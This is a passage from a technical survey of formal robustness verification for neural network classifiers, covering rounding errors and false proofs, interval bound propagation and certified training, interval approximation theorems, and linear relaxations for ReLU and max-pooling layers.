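If the midpoint doesn't violate the specification, JET halves the widest input interval and checks both halves the same way. If it rules out a violation in every box, it has proved the specification. If a box shrinks to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision and JET finds no counterexample elsewhere, it returns "unknown". On images, this splitting has the same problem as any other method that cuts the box along hundreds of axes.

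### Rounding errors and false proofs

JET's main purpose is to protect proofs from rounding errors. Single precision, the usual number format in neural networks, cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Suppose a margin equals 0.5 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴), which is −0.5. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and computes a margin of +0.5, which would wrongly count as a proof.

Outward rounding fixes this. *Learn and Verify* (2026) explains that the standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose whether to round down or up. Interval software rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value. In this example, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. The difference then lies between 0 and 2 and the margin lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

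Many interval tools do not account for rounding. The toolbox of Harapanahalli and colleagues did not at publication, and neither did *immrax* (2024), a later toolbox of the same kind. Hardware is part of the reason. The verifier PyRAT rounds outward on ordinary processors, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding direction. Repeatedly switching direction on an ordinary processor is also slow.

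Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 verification competition. The benchmark has 100 problems on networks with one hidden layer, and half of them have a counterexample. The nine problems came in three sizes, and each had a time limit of five minutes. Tsao and Talbot switched off the adversarial attacks that several tools use to look for counterexamples first, so that the test covered only the proof methods.

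| Tool | Correct answers | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT, either | 8 | 0 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 |
| JET, either | 2 | 0 |

The false proofs all concern two of the three smallest problems, for which JET, NeuralSAT and Marabou found counterexamples. In the competition, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark, presumably because an attack found the counterexamples before the proof method could produce a false proof. This somewhat reassures users who keep the attacks on, but does not protect them when an attack fails.

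Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding. This is plausible, especially for PyRAT, because its outward-rounding version timed out on the same two problems instead of giving a wrong answer. It isn't certain, because they did not rerun any tool with only the rounding changed, and a programming error could also cause false proofs.

JET's lack of wrong answers is weak evidence that it is sound, because both of its answers were counterexamples and it produced no proofs that could have been false. The argument for its soundness is that every operation rounds outward. JET timed out on the other seven problems. Tsao and Talbot suspect this is because it breaks each long weighted sum into many three-variable constraints, and because its plain intervals may be too loose. They plan to add bounds that record how neurons depend on one another.

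Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its own calculations, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that its output can fall outside that interval. For example, a verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gets exactly 1, so outward rounding does not widen the interval. If the deployed program adds the same terms in single precision as (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, it gets 0, which is outside the interval. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next.

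Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their predictions accordingly. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the deployed versions. They designed these networks to be malicious, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism. But a network doesn't have to be malicious to receive a false certificate. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary almost exactly matched the size of the allowed change.

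A wide margin reduces this risk, since ordinary rounding errors are small. For a stricter guarantee, some researchers translate the network into a C program and check it with floating-point verification tools. But a C program normally fixes the order of operations, and Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that stays sound when the order varies at random. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

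## How much can interval bounds prove about image classifiers?

IBP proves almost nothing about an image network trained in the usual way. Suppose every neuron has 576 inputs (a three-by-three grid over 64 channels) and every weight is 1/24 or −1/24, with the signs spread at random. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the weighted sum also has a typical size of 1. The interval's radius grows by a factor of 576/24 = 24, because IBP adds up absolute weights and nothing cancels. A ReLU whose input interval is centred on zero halves the radius, so it grows roughly twelvefold per layer and about three millionfold over six layers. If each pixel can change by 2/255 (two of the 255 steps between black and white), the final interval extends about 23,000 either side of a score of about 1.

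### Training against the bounds

Gowal and colleagues responded in 2018 by making the bounds part of training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores badly. They compute a second loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every rival at its upper bound. The network minimises

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

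Training starts with κ = 1 and a box of zero width, then slowly widens the box and lowers κ, typically to 1/2. Because the radius depends on the absolute values of the weights, the second loss discourages large terms that cancel each other. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method with more elaborate bounds.

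To see how tight the bounds had become, Gowal and colleagues compared the share of test images that IBP alone could prove with the share that a much slower mixed-integer solver could prove for the same networks:

| Images and pixel change | Proved by IBP alone | Proved by the slow solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, ±0.4 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ±2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
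| CIFAR-10, ±8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |

After this training, IBP misses very little except at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, but the network is less accurate. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, a network with ordinary training classified 51 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 16 per cent for the interval-trained network. IBP proved 6 per cent of the images robust to changes of 1/255.

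### Accuracies in 2026

Newer methods soften the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, for example, mixes the interval loss with the loss at an input found by an adversarial attack. CC-DIST and AD-CERT also learn from a teacher, a network already trained to resist attacks. These mixed losses no longer bound the worst case, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues, who developed AD-CERT, use α,β-CROWN for this.

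They report the following accuracies. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the class. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ±2/255 | CIFAR-10, ±8/255 | TinyImageNet, ±1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
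| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

IBP alone would probably certify fewer images than these figures suggest, at least for the last three methods, which put less weight on keeping the intervals narrow. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied this weight from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply.

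AD-CERT networks classify fewer images correctly than their teachers. At ±2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher has the same architecture as the AD-CERT network and classifies 88.7 per cent of the images correctly, 9.5 points more. The gap is 19.9 points at ±8/255 and 6.7 points on TinyImageNet. Accuracy under a strong set of attacks differs much less, at 72.4 per cent for the teacher and 68.4 per cent for the AD-CERT network at ±2/255. The teacher may therefore be robust on most of those images, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a small sample, but the difference from the AD-CERT network's 65 per cent is still large.

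The loss of accuracy is greater relative to the best unrestricted classifiers, which exceed 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, according to Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*.

Small differences in the table may reflect tuning. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at ±2/255 fell from 64.6 to 59.8 per cent. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same automated search over settings, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. For each method they kept the settings that no other setting beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. For nearly every published result, the search found a better one. At ±8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, supplied some of the best trade-offs,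 and the gains since IBP training began were marginal. Certified accuracy at this radius rose from 32.0 per cent in Gowal and colleagues' 2018 work to 35.8 per cent with AD-CERT.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. CTBench, the benchmark that supplied the IBP and MTL-IBP rows, did this. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so the published accuracies are somewhat too high.

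At ±8/255, SortNet does much better than the other networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, certifying 40.4 per cent of images with 54.8 per cent ordinary accuracy. It replaces ReLU layers with an architecture whose scores can't change faster than its inputs, so a large enough gap between the top two scores on the original image proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the label. This suggests that the plateau at this radius is partly due to ReLU networks and their training, rather than to the images.

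### Networks with tight intervals exist

As with formulas, the interval bounds of a network depend on how it is written. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

- ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between −1 and 1, IBP gives bounds of −1 to 2 for the first network and 0 to 1 for the second, which is the true range. IBP's bounds for the second network are exact on every interval because x passes through a single chain of neurons, which avoids the dependency problem.

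In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that such a rewriting exists for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs. For any positive tolerance δ, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in that set. A single input is a box of zero width, so the network also approximates f to within δ.

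The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For example, if f ranges from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.2, there are ten slices of height 0.1. A separate small network represents each slice and clips its output, so the bounds for one slice are never off by more than 0.1. If f ranges from 0.33 to 0.58 on a box, slices well below 0.33 are full throughout the box and slices well above 0.58 are empty, and the construction ensures that IBP gives exact bounds for both. The slices in between range from empty to full, so their bounds are exact too. Only the bounds for slices next to the two ends can be wrong, at most two slices at each end, so each bound on f is off by at most 0.2.

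To recognise a full slice, the network needs indicators, parts that output 1 inside a certain box and 0 a little way outside it. It needs one for every box on a grid, including large boxes made of many cells, so that IBP can cover a large input box with a single indicator instead of adding up many uncertain ones. With only three grid positions per pixel, each pixel has three possible intervals, so a network for 784-pixel MNIST images would need 3⁷⁸⁴ indicators, or about 10³⁷⁴.

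### Squashable activations

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to "squashable" activations. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different finite values on the far left and far right, or if copies of it, combined through sums and constant factors, can produce such a function.

| Activation t | How it qualifies | Levels off at |
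|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | directly | 0 and 1 |
| tanh | directly | −1 and 1 |
| ReLU | through t(1 − t(−x)) | 0 and 1 |
| Softplus | through t(1 − t(−x)) | 0 and about 1.31 |
| ELU, which levels off at −1 on the left | through t(1 − t(−x)) | −1 and 2 |

The proof squeezes such a function horizontally until it is almost a step. The difference between two shifted steps is an indicator for an interval. Summing one indicator per input and applying another step gives an indicator for a box, and the slicing argument then completes the proof. Because the near-steps are slightly inexact, the slices must be thinner, with height δ/3.

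Swish is a borderline case because the same recipe turns it into a function that levels off at 0 and about 0.73 but overshoots both values in between, which breaks the rule against decreasing. Wang and colleagues remark that their proof doesn't need this rule, which they include because arbitrary functions are impractical to bound. The turning-point rule makes Swish practical to bound. The identity function t(x) = x is not squashable because a network built from it can compute only affine functions.

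Wang and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can convert every trained network into one with tight intervals. Because IBP is fast, such a method would also give a fast way to estimate the range of any network. For outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that estimating both ends of the range to within any tolerance below 1/2 is NP-hard. At a tolerance of 1/2 the task is trivial, because 0.5 is always a good enough answer for both ends. The result leaves open whether training can find a suitable network for a particular set of images.

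### Three points that defeat intervals

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They place three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point should get a positive score and the outer two a negative one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would keep each point's class under any change smaller than 1. ReLU neurons can compute such a classifier, 1 − |x|, as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). But no ReLU network, whatever its depth or shape, lets interval analysis prove that all three points keep their class under every such change.

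The proof assumes that such a network exists. Its score is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1. The main lemma states that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, the IBP bounds for some box strictly between them include that output. The lemma's proof goes through the network one operation at a time. At an addition step, if two different pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair halfway between them also has that sum. IBP treats the two terms as independent, so its bounds allow this halfway pair even if no input produces it.

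Some box strictly inside −1 to 1 therefore has an output interval that contains 0. A slightly larger box centred on 0 has an output interval at least as wide, so IBP can't prove that the score stays positive on that larger box, even though the score does stay positive.

Network depth also affects what intervals can prove. In a second theorem, Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating classes and require the network to score them exactly 1 and −1. If the network has one hidden ReLU layer and there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), intervals fail to prove robustness to changes of α for at least one point. For α = 0.1, this happens with 25 or more points.

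The reason is that IBP adds up the absolute values of the neurons' slopes, so opposite slopes don't cancel. A score that zigzags between 1 and −1 has a slope of about 1 or −1, and each reversal needs a neuron that changes the slope by 2. If all the neurons switch on from left to right, then after ten reversals the active slopes still add up to 1 or −1, but their absolute values add up to 21. For an input change of 0.1, IBP gives an interval that extends 2.1 either side of a score of 1 or −1, so it always contains 0. Having some neurons switch on in the other direction reduces the sum of absolute slopes, but only by a limited amount. Deeper networks can avoid the problem by clipping values between layers, as the slices of Baader and colleagues do.

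### Why both theorems hold

This family of one-layer networks classifies the three points, for any c from 0 up to but not including 1:

1 − k · ReLU(x − c) − k · ReLU(−x − c), with k = 1/(1 − c)

The score is 1 from −c to c and falls to 0 at −1 and 1. Suppose x ranges from −r to r, with r larger than c. Each ReLU then ranges from 0 to r − c, and IBP subtracts both maxima, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2k(r − c). This is positive as long as r is less than (1 + c)/2:

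| c | Steepness k | Radii that IBP can prove at the middle point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | below 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | below 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | below 0.995 |

At the outer points only one ReLU is active, so IBP is exact and proves every radius below 1. For any radius below 1, IBP can therefore prove that radius for some network in the family, but no single network works for all of them. The theorem of Baader and colleagues allows an error of δ, and the impossibility result applies where the score comes closer to 0 than any fixed δ.

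Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the low certified accuracies on images, but the three-point theorem only weakly supports this. Benchmarks fix one small radius, such as 8/255, and two photographs of different things almost always differ by more than twice that in at least one pixel. Benchmarks therefore don't require certification all the way to the boundary between classes, as the theorem does. The difficulty of finding the right network and the size it may need seem more likely causes.

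### Monotone or smooth?

Mirman and colleagues say their theorems extend easily to any bounded activation that is monotone (only rises or only falls). This includes sigmoid and tanh, so choosing a smooth activation does not avoid the limits. With a non-monotone activation such as the absolute value, however, a network needs only one neuron to compute 1 − |x|, and interval analysis bounds it exactly on every box, which proves everything about the three points.

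A single Swish neuron can do the same. Swish has a dip, so one can shift and scale it to take the same value at −1 and 1, with lower values between them and higher values outside. Subtracting the neuron's output from that shared value gives the right sign everywhere, and the turning-point rule gives exact bounds. The absolute value has a kink and Swish doesn't, so the property that matters here is that the activation changes direction. The advantage may not carry over to real data. In preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with non-monotone activations made neither training nor proofs easier.

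### Networks computed in floating point

All these theorems assume exact real arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks that compute in floating point, as actual software does. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, even one with jumps, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box equal the minimum and maximum of the function's values after rounding to floating point.

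The activation must meet three mild conditions: it can output exactly zero and some moderate value, it has a threshold that separates lower outputs from higher ones, and it does not change too steeply. Correctly rounded versions of ReLU, GELU, ELU, softplus, sigmoid and tanh meet these conditions.

Exactness is possible because there are only finitely many inputs and boxes. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 0.00000006, so the three-point problem has a largest radius to prove, and a network only has to handle radii up to that one.

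Hwang and colleagues' proof relies on rounding errors. In single precision, adding 2²⁴ to a small positive number and then subtracting 2²⁴ rounds the number to an even whole number, so a layer that should be affine produces a staircase. The proof uses this effect to build exact steps, then exact indicators for boxes, and finally the target function, level by level. The construction works even with the identity activation, which isn't squashable.

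The theorem assumes a fixed order of additions, and its interval rules round to the nearest number, as the network does. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover hardware that reorders the sums, the problem Szász and colleagues exploited. Network size is again the main practical obstacle. Hwang and colleagues published code for their construction, but the proof uses an indicator for every box on which the function reaches a given level. Single precision has about two billion numbers between −1 and 1, so a network with just one input may need indicators for up to 2 × 10¹⁸ intervals.

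## How do linear bounds tighten the result, above all for max pooling?

Linear bounds reduce IBP's dependency problem. The verifier bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the neurons before it, and combines these functions until only the inputs remain. It applies the input intervals last, so terms with opposite signs can cancel first. The scheme goes back to CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and to DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

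### Two lines for each ReLU

Affine layers are already linear, and so is any ReLU that stays on one piece throughout the box. An unstable ReLU, whose input x ranges from l below zero to u above it, needs two lines:

- **Upper line.** ReLU bends upwards, so the straight line between its end points (l, 0) and (u, u) never lies below it. That line is u(x − l)/(u − l).
- **Lower line.** Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 will do. For positive x, αx is at most x, and for negative x it is at most 0.

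To find an upper bound on a score, the verifier replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower bound, it swaps the two. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until it reaches the inputs. A linear function on a box takes its extreme values at corners, and the centre-and-radius rule computes these values exactly.

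In the small network with classes A and B, let t = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, t ranges from −1.2 to 1.8, and the two neurons are h₁ = ReLU(t) and h₂ = ReLU(−t). Their upper lines give:

- h₁ ≤ 1.8(t + 1.2)/3 = 0.6t + 0.72
- h₂ ≤ 1.2(−t + 1.8)/3 = −0.4t + 0.72
- h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2t + 1.44 ≤ 1.8

IBP gave 3.0 for this sum, and the true maximum is 1.8, so here the linear bound is exact.

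In an example from Singh and colleagues, the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and the neurons are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU receives a value between −2 and 2, so their linear upper bounds are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. When the verifier adds these bounds, x₂ cancels, leaving an upper bound of x₁ + 2 on the neurons' sum, which is at most 3. IBP gives an upper bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2.

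The full example has a second hidden layer and two scores. Bounding each score separately gives ranges of 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, which overlap and so don't prove the specification. Bounding the difference between the scores by substituting backwards through the layers gives a margin of at least 1, which does prove it.

The extra precision takes more time to compute. The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier must first run a backward substitution for every neuron in the earlier layers. With L layers of at most n neurons, one substitution takes time proportional to n²L, and there are up to nL neurons. IBP handles the whole network in about the time of one substitution.

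### Choosing the lower slope

The lines 0 and x are both valid lower bounds for a ReLU, and keeping both would be tighter. But a neuron that sums p unstable ReLUs with positive weights would then have 2ᵖ lower bounds, so each ReLU gets only one lower line. DeepPoly uses the line αx with α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* describes a common version of CROWN in which the lower line is parallel to the upper one.

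The choice matters a great deal for the lower bound on h₁ + h₂, whose true minimum is 0:

| Choice of slopes | α for h₁ | α for h₂ | Lower bound on h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest area | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Parallel to the upper line | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| Equal slopes | any α | the same α | 0 |

The first two are worse than IBP, which gives 0. Area is measured for one neuron at a time, but the best line for a neuron also depends on the other neurons. α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2021, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to raise the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false proof. As Le and colleagues note, each step requires another full backward pass.

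### Fitting lines to curves

The same scheme works for any activation that fits between two lines. For sigmoid and tanh on an interval containing zero, DeepPoly draws each line through one end of the curve, using the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. For tanh between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.42x + 0.34, which is 0.34 above the curve at x = 0.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) describe a more general method in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. They fix a slope m and shift the line upwards until it lies on or above the curve. The shift needed is the largest value of f(x) − mx on the interval, which occurs either at an end or where the curve has slope m. With m = 0.8, tanh has this slope at x = ±0.48, and the largest value is 0.062. The upper line is 0.8x + 0.062, which is far tighter at the centre. Since the shift makes the bound valid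 for any slope, gradient descent can tune m just as it tunes α.

Some activations, such as Mish, defined as x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), have no convenient formula for the points with a given slope. For these, Kern and colleagues enclose the curve once between two piecewise-linear functions and shift lines until they touch those functions instead of the curve. This requires only a limit on how steep the curve can be. Their code for bounding a shared set of activations is 154 lines long, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN, and their bounds verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods. They also treat Swish. The activations need not be smooth or piecewise linear, and the equation-system method's restrictions on formulas don't apply.

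### Why max pooling is harder

A ReLU has one input and a single best upper line. Max pooling has several inputs, so its upper bound is a plane (or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and there may be no best one. Let a and b both range from 0 to 1. Because the maximum bends upwards, a plane lies above it everywhere if it does so at the four corners. Three such planes are:

| Upper plane | At (0, 0) | At (1, 0) and (0, 1) | At (1, 1) | At the centre |
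|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (a + b + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| True maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

None of the three planes is lowest everywhere. Volume can't rank them either, because the volume under a plane depends only on its height at the centre, which is 1 for all three. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) remarks that max pooling had received little attention and had no standard relaxation.

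Unless one input is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly's upper bound for a max-pooling window is a constant, the largest upper bound of any input. A constant has no terms that could cancel against others, so at this point the upper bound is no tighter than IBP's. For the lower bound, DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower bound.

### Max pooling as a chain of ReLUs

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid the choice of plane in *CAPM* by replacing max pooling with its exact ReLU form:

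max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). If b is at most a, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is a. If b is larger, the result is a + (b − a) = b. For a whole window, the method starts from 0 and compares the values one at a time, so a two-by-two window takes four ReLUs. Starting from 0 is safe because pooling follows a ReLU in these networks, so the values are never negative.

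The intervals for a and b give the range of b − a, which determines the usual linear bounds on ReLU(b − a). When a and b range from 0 to 1, b − a ranges from −1 to 1, so ReLU(b − a) is at most (b − a + 1)/2. Adding a gives the upper bound (a + b + 1)/2 on max(a, b), the third plane in the table. The lower bound is a + α(b − a), a weighted average of the two inputs.

Bai and colleagues added max-pooling layers to standard test networks with 90,000 to 2.5 million parameters. They used 100 correctly classified images per network to compare CAPM with DeepPoly and with the method of *PRIMA* (2021), which bounds small groups of neurons together. The table gives some of their MNIST results, with the share of images proved robust and the average time per image. "Adversarial" means the network was trained on attacked images.

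| Network, training and pixel change | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| convSmall, ordinary, ±0.03 | 65%, 1 s | 40%, 9 s | 79%, 230 s |
| convSmall, adversarial, ±0.04 | 84%, 2 s | 53%, 8 s | 85%, 150 s |
| convMed, adversarial, ±0.04 | 89%, 5 s | 87%, 11 s | 93%, 59 s |
| convBig, ordinary, ±0.01 | 73%, 338 s | 86%, 1,493 s | 86%, 5,560 s |

On MNIST, CAPM's advantage is speed. PRIMA verified at least as many images in every case listed, and DeepPoly did too on the largest network. Still, CAPM verified 65 per cent of images on a small network with ordinary training, whereas plain intervals verify almost none on networks trained this way.

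The results on CIFAR-10 favour CAPM much more. On convSmall with changes of 0.0024, CAPM verified 87.5 per cent of the images, PRIMA 26 per cent and DeepPoly 25 per cent. On convBig with changes of 0.0006, PRIMA needed 6.5 days for 100 images and DeepPoly needed three. CAPM was about 40 times faster than PRIMA and about 20 times faster than DeepPoly. PRIMA's extra work on groups of neurons hardly improved on DeepPoly's result on convSmall, which suggests that the loose bounds on max pooling were the bottleneck.

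In a separate comparison on MNIST, CAPM verified 66 to 97 per cent of the images and α,β-CROWN verified 0 to 37 per cent. The gap is weak evidence about α,β-CROWN's bounds, because Bai and colleagues counted every image that triggered its branch and bound as unverified. They did so because branch and bound needed over 13 GB of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image on these networks.

### Lines for a whole block

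Xiao, Ma and colleagues keep max pooling and look for a better plane. Their method, MaxLin, appears in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024). Let xᵢ be the input with the largest upper bound uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower bound, and let uⱼ be the second-largest upper bound in the window. If lᵢ is at least uⱼ, the maximum is simply xᵢ. Otherwise the upper plane is

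uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

As xᵢ goes from lᵢ to uᵢ, this upper bound rises in a straight line from uⱼ to uᵢ. It is therefore never below xᵢ or uⱼ, and none of the other inputs can exceed uⱼ. For the lower bound, MaxLin uses the input whose interval has the highest midpoint.

The three rules differ when the inputs have different ranges. With a from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 1, they give:

| Method | Upper plane | At the centre | Highest value in the box |
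|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CAPM | (2a + b + 2)/3 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| MaxLin | a/2 + 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

An earlier method, Ti-Lin, from *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022), minimises the volume between the planes for the pooling layer alone. Xiao and colleagues argue that a method should minimise this volume for the ReLU and pooling layers together, and state that MaxLin's upper plane does so. At the midpoint of an unstable ReLU's input interval, the ReLU's upper line equals u/2, where u is the input's upper bound. The best upper plane for the pooling layer is therefore the one with the lowest value at the point where every pooled input is half its upper bound.

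The printed proof has a gap, because it halves the plane's constant term along with the rest. The conclusion still holds if every pooled input has a lower bound of 0. Any valid plane is at least uᵢ at the corner where xᵢ = uᵢ and all other inputs are 0. At the opposite corner, where xᵢ = 0 and the others are at their upper bounds, it is at least uⱼ, where j is one of those other inputs. Halfway between the two corners, the plane is therefore at least (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2, which is exactly the height of MaxLin's plane there.

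Xiao and colleagues measured the largest pixel change that each method could certify, usually averaged over ten images per network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. CNN-Cert is an older verifier for convolutional networks.

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 | 10 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 | 8 min |
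| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 | 3 min |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 38 min |
| TinyImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 3.1 h |

In a second set of tests, MaxLin's radii were 14 to 62 per cent larger than DeepPoly's at almost the same speed. MaxLin also worked on versions of LeNet with sigmoid, tanh and arctan activations. Ten images is a small sample, but MaxLin improved on CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin on every network.

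The colour results are less useful than the percentages suggest. One brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the radii for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are all below half a step. A stored picture with 256 brightness levels can't change by less than one step, so these certificates cover no stored picture except the original. The CIFAR-10 changes in the CAPM tests are also too small to reach another stored picture. Networks trained for verification can be certified at much larger radii, 2/255 and 8/255, but they lose accuracy.

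### A limit that no choice of lines removes

Tuning α changes only the lower line of a ReLU. The upper line is already the best possible, and together with the lines 0 and x it forms a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of one unstable ReLU. A linear program can use all three lines for every neuron, which gives tighter bounds than using two. But Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that no fast method of this family can give tighter bounds than the triangle allows, however it picks its lines. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this barrier and a way past it.

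The barrier already affects max pooling over two inputs. For a and b between 0 and 1, their maximum equals a + ReLU(b − a), which the triangle bounds above by (a + b + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1, and the interval rule for max pooling finds it without linear bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that the triangle cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

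Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier by considering a and b separately instead of only their difference. ReLU(b − a) is at most 1 − a because b is at most 1, and at most b because a is at least 0. Adding a to both gives the upper planes 1 and a + b, whose average is the triangle's plane. With both planes, the bound on the maximum is exactly 1. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of inputs to find the one that a given point violates most. On standard test networks, their fast version proved more than any method limited by the triangle could.

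### Several neurons at once

Bounding neurons jointly removes another loss. In the two-neuron example of Singh and colleagues, the ReLUs receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges from −2 to 2, but never independently, because |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2. The pairs that can occur form a diamond inside the square. On that diamond,

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1,

as one can check at its four corners. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the sum is at most x₁ + 1, and so at most 2. This is the true maximum, whereas separate lines gave 3.

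According to *PRIMA*, treating n neurons separately gives a region larger than the joint one by a factor exponential in n. Computing the joint region for a whole layer is intractable, so PRIMA works on small, overlapping groups and approximates each group's region. Even this takes considerable time, as the running times in the CAPM comparison show.

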